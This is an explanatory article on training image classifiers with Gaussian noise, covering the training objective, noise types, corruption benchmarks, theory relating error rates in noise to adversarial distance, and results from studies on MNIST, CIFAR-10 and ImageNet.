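# Training image classifiers on Gaussian noise: effects on adversarial robustness and on other kinds of noise

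## How noise training works and how robustness is measured

Gaussian noise augmentation is a method of training image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a picture. During training, the software adds a random number drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each pixel value of an image and keeps the label unchanged. The classifier learns to give the same label to a clean picture and its noisy copies.

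Researchers have tested whether training on Gaussian noise also protects classifiers against other changes to an image. One test uses adversarial perturbations, which are changes, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. Noise training makes these attacks only slightly harder. The other test uses different kinds of image damage, such as faulty pixels, blur and fog, and its results depend heavily on the type of damage and the training recipe.

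Most of the experiments use one of two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has far more pictures, at larger sizes, in 1,000 classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the noise on that scale, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

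### The training objective

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable weights, written θ. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training images small, where the loss L measures how little probability the network gives to the correct label. Noise training takes a second average, over the noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, state the objective as

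$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)} \left[ L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, D the distribution the images come from, and δ the noise. The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value gets an independent draw of noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Clip sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

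The inner average cannot be computed exactly, so training estimates it by sampling noise. For each image in a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the software draws 3,072 random numbers, one per pixel value, adds them to the image and clips the result. It runs the noisy images through the network, computes the loss against the original labels and how that loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this batch size and went through the CIFAR-10 training set 200 times. They drew new noise for every image each time, so the network almost never received the same noisy image twice. The noise distribution does not depend on the weights, so the procedure does not search for the network's weak points.

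### Choices that differ between studies

"Training with σ = 0.4" can mean different things in different papers. Rusak and colleagues either keep σ fixed or pick it at random from a short list (0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 in one version). Ford and colleagues draw σ uniformly between zero and an upper limit and report the limit, so their network labelled 0.4 trained on noise with an average σ of 0.2.

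The share of noisy images also varies. Rusak and colleagues add noise to half of each batch to preserve accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues add it to every image, although they sometimes draw a σ so close to zero that the image is almost clean. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share from none of the training set to all of it, with σ fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Making a tenth of the training images noisy was enough for most of the improvement on test images with the same noise.

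Clipping removes a good deal of the noise when the noise is strong. An ImageNet picture at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so unclipped noise with σ = 0.5 would have a total length (the square root of its summed squares) of about 194. Rusak and colleagues report an average length of 135 at that strength. Clipping accounts for a gap of about that size, since a value of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5 in either direction and a white pixel cannot get any whiter.

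The strength of the noise also depends on whether it is added before or after the image is normalised. Networks usually receive normalised images, which for ImageNet means subtracting a mean and dividing by roughly 0.23. Rusak and colleagues add noise before this step. Noise with the same σ added afterwards would be less than a quarter as strong on the original pixel scale.

Training can start from random weights or continue from an already trained network, which is called fine-tuning. Ford and colleagues started from random weights. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on clean ImageNet pictures, and trained it with noise for another 30 to 90 passes through the data. They also tried 120 passes from random weights and got worse results. The two groups disagree about how much noise training helps against other kinds of image damage, and some of that disagreement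 may come from their different training methods and network designs.

### Kinds of noise

Transfer experiments train a network on one kind of noise and test it on another. The table shows how five common kinds of noise change a single pixel value x, before clipping.

| Noise | New pixel value | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x plus a draw from N(0, σ²) | σ |
| Uniform | x plus a draw from anywhere between −w and w, all equally likely | width w |
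| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) | 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, otherwise x | p |
| Shot (Poisson) | k/c, where k is a random count with mean c·x | c (smaller means stronger) |
| Speckle | x plus x times a draw from N(0, σ²) | σ |

The rules for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise follow *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a noise-resistant network design that includes the formulas behind the standard benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who built that benchmark, describe physical causes of these noises in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from light arriving in discrete packets, and bit errors can produce impulse noise.

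Some of these are similar to Gaussian noise. Uniform noise between −w and w has standard deviation w/√3 and differs mainly in having no rare large values. Shot noise has standard deviation √(x/c), so it is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. For a mid-grey pixel, this is about 0.09 at c = 60 and 0.41 at c = 3, which is about the same range as the Gaussian strengths on Rusak's list. The standard deviation of speckle noise is directly proportional to brightness.

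Unlike the other kinds of noise, salt-and-pepper noise replaces a few values with the minimum or maximum and leaves the rest unchanged. If 3% of the values in a mid-grey picture are replaced this way, the root-mean-square change is about 0.087, close to that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, but 97% of the values stay the same. A network could cope with Gaussian noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels and with salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring outliers, and there is no obvious reason why learning to do the first should help it do the second.

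The same type of noise can also be implemented differently. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), salt-and-pepper noise turns a whole pixel black or white. The benchmark's impulse noise is a colour version that changes the red, green and blue values separately. Geirhos and colleagues also converted pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the picture much weaker relative to the noise.

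### Random damage and chosen damage

Ford and colleagues describe both sorts of robustness through the error set E, the collection of all possible inputs that the network gets wrong. Around a clean image, random noise produces a cloud of nearby inputs, and some fraction μ of the cloud falls inside E. That fraction is the error rate in noise. Averaged over many images, it gives average-case robustness: accuracy on randomly damaged pictures. Worst-case robustness concerns the distance from the clean image to the nearest point of E. If that distance is at most ε, an attacker who may change the image by ε can make the network fail, however rare such points are. Formally, the first quantity is the probability that a randomly corrupted image lies outside E, and the second is

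$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}\left[\, d(x, E) > \varepsilon \,\right]$$

where p is the distribution of clean images and d a distance. A network with an error rate of one in a thousand in noise looks excellent on average. It can still have an error right next to every image.

The literature mostly uses two distances to measure perturbations. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. An attack budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses the customary budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should not change.

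Average-case robustness is easy to estimate, since one only has to add noise and count errors. The worst case is hard. Exact computation is intractable in general, so researchers attack the network and report how often it survives. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

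$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big) \right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves the result back into S, the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The attack repeats this many times, often from several random starting points near the image. Ford and colleagues used 100 steps of size ε/25, enough to cross the allowed region twice. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

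Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce and colleagues stress, because a better attack might have broken more images. A poorly chosen step size or too few steps makes a network look more robust than it is. Gradient masking has the same effect, because the network's gradients are zero or misleading and don't help PGD find adversarial images. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Certificates prove a lower bound instead, and one of them comes from a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noised copies of the image.

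The most established defence is adversarial training, which replaces the random noise with the output of an attack. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss over allowed perturbations, rather than the average loss over random ones as in noise training. Each training step runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the resulting images. This requires several extra passes through the network for every batch, whereas noise training needs only a random number generator to perturb the images.

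### How long the noise is

It is tempting to think that a network which tolerates heavy noise must also tolerate a much smaller adversarial change. On CIFAR-10 the sizes are easy to work out. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Each squared noise value averages σ², so the squared length of the noise averages 3,072 × σ², and its typical ℓ2 length is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$$

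Because the noise has so many independent values, its length hardly varies. At σ = 0.1, which many studies count as mild, nearly every draw has an ℓ2 length between 5.4 and 5.7 before clipping. The usual ℓ2 attack budget is 0.5, so this noise is about eleven times longer than the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Gaussian noise as short as the budget would have σ of about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps per value.

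Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 also exceeds the adversarial budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance. It changes about three quarters of the pixel values by more than that, and the largest single change in a CIFAR-10 image is typically around 0.37, about twelve times the budget.

The attacker's advantage comes entirely from choosing the direction. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 dimensions and puts very little into any particular direction, while an attacker can put the full length of a perturbation into the direction that most disrupts the network's prediction. A network may therefore handle random noise of length 5.5 almost perfectly and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of length 0.5.

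### The corruption benchmarks

The usual tests of robustness to non-adversarial corruption are two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and the other twelve cover blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Some papers report accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Others report the mean corruption error, where lower is better. It divides the network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the 15 ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

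Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the fifteen corruptions to be new to the network, and they discourage training on them. Gaussian noise augmentation trains the network on at least one of them, and arguably on all three noises. Rusak and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions alone, which is fairer for a noise-trained network. Speckle noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich supply separately for tuning, is not among the fifteen.

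The file format also affects measured robustness. The published ImageNet-C pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files, so those with Gaussian noise also carry faint compression damage. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory but 10% on the published files, even though the two sets of pictures look almost identical to people.

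## What theory predicts: why random noise should help a little

When the noise is weak, training on noisy copies of an image is almost equivalent to training on the clean image with an extra term in the loss that is smaller for networks whose outputs change slowly as the pixels change. Such networks tend to be harder to attack. A separate calculation, which links the error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest error, can be used to estimate how much harder.

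### Weak noise as a penalty

Hold the weights fixed and treat the loss L as a function of the n pixel values. For a small noise vector δ, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta$$

where ∇L is the gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Averaging over the noise removes the gradient term, because δ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. In the last term, the products of the noise on two different pixel values average to zero and the squares average to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

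$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[L(x+\delta)\right] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace, Tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which are the curvatures of the loss along each pixel value.

This is not yet a penalty on gradients. Take the squared error, L = ½ Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)², where fₖ is the network's k-th output and yₖ its target. Differentiating twice gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H = \sum_k \|\nabla f_k\|^2 + \sum_k (f_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2 f_k$$

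where ∇²fₖ is the sum of the second derivatives of the output. The sum of squared gradients measures how steep the outputs are and cannot be negative. The other sum can be negative without limit, so nobody could safely minimize the whole expression in place of noise training.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the troublesome sum drops out at the minimum. Under squared error, the best output for an image is the average of its labels, and weak noise shifts that optimum only by an amount proportional to σ². At the optimum, fₖ − yₖ therefore averages to order σ². Since the sum has a factor of σ²/2, its contribution is of order σ⁴. The remaining penalty is (σ²/2) Σₖ ‖∇fₖ‖², which is a Tikhonov regularizer because it penalizes the derivatives of the fitted function. The argument requires weak noise, a large data set and a network flexible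 enough to reach the average label.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for that case, with noise added to the input and to the inner layers as well. With only two classes, the input part is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\; p(1-p)\, \|\nabla z\|^2$$

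where z is the difference between the two class scores and p the probability that the network computes from it. Bishop has a cross-entropy version too, with 1/(p(1−p)) in front of the squared gradient of p. The two agree, since the gradient of p is p(1−p) times the gradient of z.

To cause an error, an attacker has to bring z down to zero. If z changes at a constant rate, the shortest distance to that boundary is z/‖∇z‖, so a smaller gradient at the same score means a more distant boundary. But because of the factor p(1−p), the network can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without moving the boundary. For example, a classifier with z = 4.6 and a gradient of length 20 is 99% confident, and its nearest error is at distance 0.23. Doubling its scores gives z = 9.2, a gradient of length 40 and 99.99% confidence. The penalty falls by a factor of about 24, but the nearest error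 is still at distance 0.23.

### Where the expansion fails

That loophole exists only for weak noise, and the noise used in practice is not weak. At σ = 0.1, the more confident classifier's score varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 40 = 4, and about 1% of the copies fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The expansion gives an average loss of 0.0009, but numerical integration gives about 0.030, more than thirty times as much. About three fifths of that loss comes from the misclassified copies. Doubling the scores again raises the true average loss to about 0.036, because confident mistakes incur a large loss. At realistic noise strengths, then, the training objective does penalize errors on noisy copies, and the second-order term captures little of that penalty.

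The derivation also breaks down in two other ways. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Their slopes change only at kinks, which a Taylor expansion at the clean image does not capture, and a noise vector of length 5.5 crosses many of them. Clipping also keeps the gradient term from averaging to zero, because a white pixel can only get darker. At σ = 0.1, its value falls by 0.04 on average.

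Camuto and colleagues checked how much the higher-order terms matter. In fully connected networks with 256 units per layer, their penalty was larger than the remainder at initialization and throughout the first 100 training steps, though a linear approximation would be expected to hold best early in training. They also trained networks on photographs of house numbers, using the penalty instead of noise, and the test loss followed a similar course to that of networks trained with noise. This is indirect evidence that the penalty captures most of the effect on ordinary test loss, but it doesn't show whether the two methods produce the same resistance to attack.

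### Replacing the noise with a formula

If the effect of noise is a known term in the loss, one can add that term instead of training with noise. Bishop proposed either minimizing the penalized loss directly or training without noise and then correcting the weights with a formula. Bishop showed that both methods are equivalent to training with noise when σ is small.

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, wanted a substitute that also works for strong noise. The average loss over noisy copies has no convenient formula, so they use the loss of the average output instead:

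$$L\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[f(x+\delta)],\, y\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

The inequality is Jensen's and holds for the usual convex losses. The first layer is linear, so Gaussian noise on the pixels makes the input to each of its units Gaussian, with a mean m and standard deviation s that are easy to compute. The unit applies a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The method passes these averages through the remaining layers as if those layers were linear. The calculation takes about one extra pass through the network.

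They compared the formula with enlarging the training set up to 21-fold with noisy copies, using two small networks and three data sets. They measured robustness as the share of test images whose predicted label stayed the same after they added random noise, averaged over noise strengths from 0 to 0.5. Among networks that kept nearly their original accuracy on clean images, the formula matched or beat 3-fold to 21-fold augmentation. On CIFAR-10, it made one of the two networks about twice as robust as the best augmentation did.

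These results concern only Gaussian noise, because Alfadly and colleagues did not attack the networks. There is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to adversarial attacks. For a linear network, the average output over the noise is the clean output, so the extra term would repeat the clean loss and have no further effect on the gradients. The formula leaves out the spread of the outputs around their average, which Bishop's penalty measures. Minimizing a lower bound also does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds will fall.

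### From error rate to distance

For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. Let the decision boundary be a flat plane at ℓ2 distance d from a correctly classified image, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. A noisy copy lands on the wrong side if the component of the noise along u is greater than d. That component, u·δ, is a weighted sum of independent normal draws. It is therefore itself normal, with mean zero and variance σ²‖u‖² = σ². The error rate is

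$$\mu = \mathbb{P}\left[\,u\cdot\delta > d\,\right] = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for error rates below one half. Ford and colleagues based their comparison of noise and attacks on this relation, which does not include the number of pixels.

| Error rate in noise, μ | Distance d if σ = 0.1 | Distance d if σ = 0.2 |
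|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The distance grows very slowly down each column. Cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. To reach 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the error rate has to fall below about 3 in 10 million. The tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−d²/2σ²), so each further step of the same size requires cutting the error rate by a larger factor. Larger distances soon become impractical to reach this way. Ford and colleagues note that moving the nearest error beyond 5.0 would take an error rate below one in 10¹⁵, even in very heavy noise with σ = 0.6.

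Training has trouble pushing the error rate that low because so few noisy copies are misclassified. If each of 200 passes through the data uses fresh noise, the network trains on 200 noisy copies of every image. At an error rate of 0.01%, it would misclassify one of the 10,000 copies made from every fifty images. Copies close to the boundary still contribute some loss, but they also become rare.

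Moving across the table increases the distance more effectively. The distance d is 2.33 times the noise strength at which the error rate reaches 1%, so if training raises that strength, d rises in proportion. Doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles d from 0.23 to 0.47, and a strength of 0.215 gives 0.5. For a single flat boundary, lowering the error rate at a fixed noise strength is equivalent to raising the strength at a fixed error rate, since a classifier with d = 0.5 errs 3 times in 10 million at σ = 0.1 and once in a hundred at σ = 0.215. In practice the two differ, because strong noise moves images far enough to produce errors that training can correct.

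Networks do not learn to handle strong noise well. CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy was 62.2%. Networks therefore seem far from achieving an error rate of 1% around most images at σ = 0.215. Even at σ = 0.1, a network trained at that strength had an error rate of at least 0.1% around about 40% of the test images. If the boundaries are flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31, well inside the usual budget.

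The theory predicts less protection against ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker who changes every pixel value by ε, each in its most harmful direction, moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are distributed like random normal numbers, that sum is about 44 times their ℓ2 length. An error at ℓ2 distance 0.23 is then at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.005, or 1.3 brightness steps. To withstand the usual attack budget of 8 steps, a classifier would need an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, which corresponds to an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.6.

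### Why random noise rarely finds the worst direction

The derivation also shows that choosing the direction gives the attacker an advantage of a factor of about √n. Noise has a typical length of σ√n, but its component along any direction fixed in advance has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. √n is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on an ImageNet picture of the usual size. On CIFAR-10, noise at σ = 0.1 typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards the nearest error. To move it 0.5 that way, the noise would have to exceed five standard deviations, which gives the figure of 3 in 10 million.

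Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, described the gap between random and adversarial robustness in general terms. They measured how far an image must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is √n times the adversarial distance, up to a constant that varies with the direction drawn. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived a √n factor for linear classifiers and uniform noise. The factor arises because moving one unit along a random direction typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with an error at distance 0.23, half of all random directions reach the boundary only at a distance of about 19 or more.

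Their theorem for neural networks requires nearly flat boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. The condition on the boundary with each nearby class is

$$\kappa\, d \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on how much certainty one wants. The reason for the 1/n is that the image travels about √n·d almost parallel to the boundary. Over that stretch, a boundary with radius R bends by about nd²/2R, and this has to be small compared with d.

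This requirement is severe. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 0.23, R must be at least 3,500 even at the most favourable value of ζ, while the space of possible images is only 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so networks that violate it may still show the √n gap. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three networks and saw little bending except where the regions of several classes meet. They did not estimate κ, which is hard to do in so many dimensions.

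Their measurements test a milder version of the claim. If an attacker can search anywhere within a random subspace of m dimensions, the predicted distance to the boundary is √(n/m) times the adversarial distance. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that is only ten times as far. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the average measured distances were within 10% of the prediction for subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. This strongly supports the claim that the boundaries are flat at that scale. The predicted distance along a single random direction is much larger, and the measurements do not extend that far.

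Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) draw a harsher conclusion from a similar picture in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They prove that random noise of a fixed total length crosses a flat boundary with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Finding the nearby error by sampling would then take exponentially many noisy copies, so they conclude that noise training is an inefficient defence. The result depends on fixing the total length, which makes the noise per pixel weaker as images get larger. If σ per pixel is fixed instead, as in ordinary noise augmentation, the error rate is Φ(−d/σ) for images of any size. Errors then stay common in any number of dimensions if d/σ is small, though this requires noise of enormous total length.

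Sutton and colleagues' experiments fit a flat decision boundary less well than their theorem does. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, attacked each image with a gradient-based method, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on about 41% of the vulnerable test images. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, this would happen for about 3 images in 100,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference. So could an attack that overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of 1.6, which is quite plausible because they searched along a single attack direction for each image.

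### How much depends on flat boundaries

If decision boundaries are close to flat, noise training should increase the distance to the nearest error, because it lowers the error rate in noise. The gain should look much larger in tests with random noise than in tests with attacks. For example, when a network's error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 10% to 0.1%, the distance to its nearest error grows only from 0.13 to 0.31. Stronger training noise should help more, until the network can no longer classify the noisy images.

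Unless the boundary is flat, the error rate alone is almost no guide to the distance from a clean image to the nearest error. Suppose the error set consisted of everything outside a sphere of radius 5.7 around a CIFAR-10 image. The error rate at σ = 0.1 would be about 1%, as for the plane at distance 0.23, but the nearest error would be 25 times further away. If the error set instead included a thin spike reaching almost to the image, random noise would practically never hit it. Training on noise would then not tend to remove the spike, and an attacker could still find it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to any shape of boundary, but it limits the distance from a typical noisy copy rather than from the clean image. At error rate μ, the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error cannot exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

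Ford and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images they examined lay close to the linear relation. A clear exception was a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations well, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The digits are almost entirely black and white, and the network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels small changes but not large ones, so the network's decision boundary is far from a plane.

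## Attacks on noise-trained classifiers

The direct way to test the theory is to train a network on noisy images and then attack it with no noise added to the test images. Researchers have done this since 2014, and most found that noise training improves robustness a little. The gain depends on how strong the noise was and how large a perturbation the attacker could use, and both vary widely between experiments.

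### Early tests on handwritten digits

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where they used random noise as a control for adversarial training. They worked with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, on the MNIST digits. Their attack moved each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the loss, which left the digits readable to people.

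In one control, each training pixel was moved up or down at random by exactly 0.25. In the other, uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 was added.

| Training | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random steps of ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise up to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Neither kind of noise is Gaussian, but the random steps closely resemble the attack. The random steps and the attack both move each pixel by exactly 0.25 and differ only in which pixels go up and which go down. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible patterns, and training samples a tiny fraction of them. Goodfellow and colleagues report only one figure for each control, so the three-point gain and the one-point loss could both be ordinary variation between training runs.

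"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the failure of noise training to prevent adversarial examples to the noise's zero mean. If a network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the noise leaves that score unchanged on average. Many noisy images are therefore no harder to classify than the originals, and some are easier. The paper describes adversarial training as a search for hard examples among the noisy images.

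Zero-mean noise can still be useful, because the gradient penalty derived by Bishop comes from the spread around the mean. A more serious problem is that this spread is small compared with the attack. With 784 normally distributed weights, the attack changes the score by about 22 times the standard deviation that the random steps produce. Training on the random steps therefore almost never exposes the network to a score change as large as the attack's.

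The attack takes only one step, and a stronger one could only have raised the error rates. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, which had learned to resist this particular attack, so its 17.9% error rate may make it look more robust than it was. The noise-trained networks clearly failed even against this weaker attack.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did use Gaussian noise, again on MNIST. Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, they measured how large a perturbation the attack needed. For each image x and a chosen wrong label l, the attack looked for the perturbation r that minimized

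$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r,\, l)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. The attack used one value of c for all images, chosen to make it succeed on more than 99% of them. The table gives the results for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

| Training | Error on clean test images | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
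| Noise on the input, σ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the input and hidden layers, σ = 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Contractive penalty and noise on the input | 2.2% | 0.108 |

Training with noise on the input increased the distortion of the adversarial examples by 9%. Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared pixel change, but the sizes suggest that they also took the square root. In that case, the average perturbation grew from an ℓ2 length of about 2.4 to 2.7. Otherwise, it grew by only about 4.5%.

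The contractive penalty adds a term to the loss for the size of each layer's derivatives with respect to its inputs. Training with weak noise imposes a similar penalty on the network as a whole. The contractive penalty increased the distortion by 17% alone and by 24% in combination with noise. These results show that penalizing the derivatives has a modest effect of the kind the theory predicts, but not that the penalty is better than noise in general, since stronger noise might have achieved as much.

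Gu and Rigazio also trained a network to remove Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and placed it in front of the classifier. This lowered the error rate on existing adversarial images from 99.9% to 4.9%, almost as well as a network trained to clean adversarial images. But an attacker can calculate gradients through both the added network and the classifier. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the classifier combined with the network trained on adversarial images, fooling the combination took an average distortion of only 0.051, compared with 0.087 for the classifier alone. They report the same weakness for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

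### Noise tolerance and distance to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues repeated the test with much larger networks and stronger noise, and measured resistance to noise and to attack on the same images. On CIFAR-10 they compared an ordinarily trained network, a noise-trained one and the adversarially trained one that Mądry and colleagues had released. The noise-trained network was a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. On ImageNet they trained Inception v3 with and without noise, but included no adversarially trained network because they knew of no robust one that was publicly available. The noise-trained networks in this comparison used σ up to 0.4.

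For each test image, they estimated the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies and the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error that PGD could find within a distance of 1. If the decision boundary were flat, the two would be proportional.

On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the noise strength and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise strength, while adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the flat-boundary relation, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it may have understated this gap.

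They also ran PGD attacks with fixed budgets. Noise training improved adversarial accuracy, but adversarial training improved it more. They describe the gain from noise training as moderate and show the accuracies only in plots.

These results limit the use of noise as a substitute for an attack. Ford and colleagues propose evaluating defences by their error rate on noisy images, which takes little compute to measure. This metric can reveal a defence that does nothing, but it cannot be used to rank a noise-trained network against an adversarially trained one. The noise-trained network was trained on the kind of noise used in the test, so it would score better even though it is easier to attack.

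### Training images and test images

Noise training does not make a network reliable on noisy images, even at the noise strength used in training. Ford and colleagues trained networks at different noise strengths and tested each at the strength used to train it. The table shows their accuracy on noisy copies of the training images and of unseen test images.

| Data set | σ | Training images | Test images | Gap in points |
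|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 85.7% | 70.9% | 14.8 |
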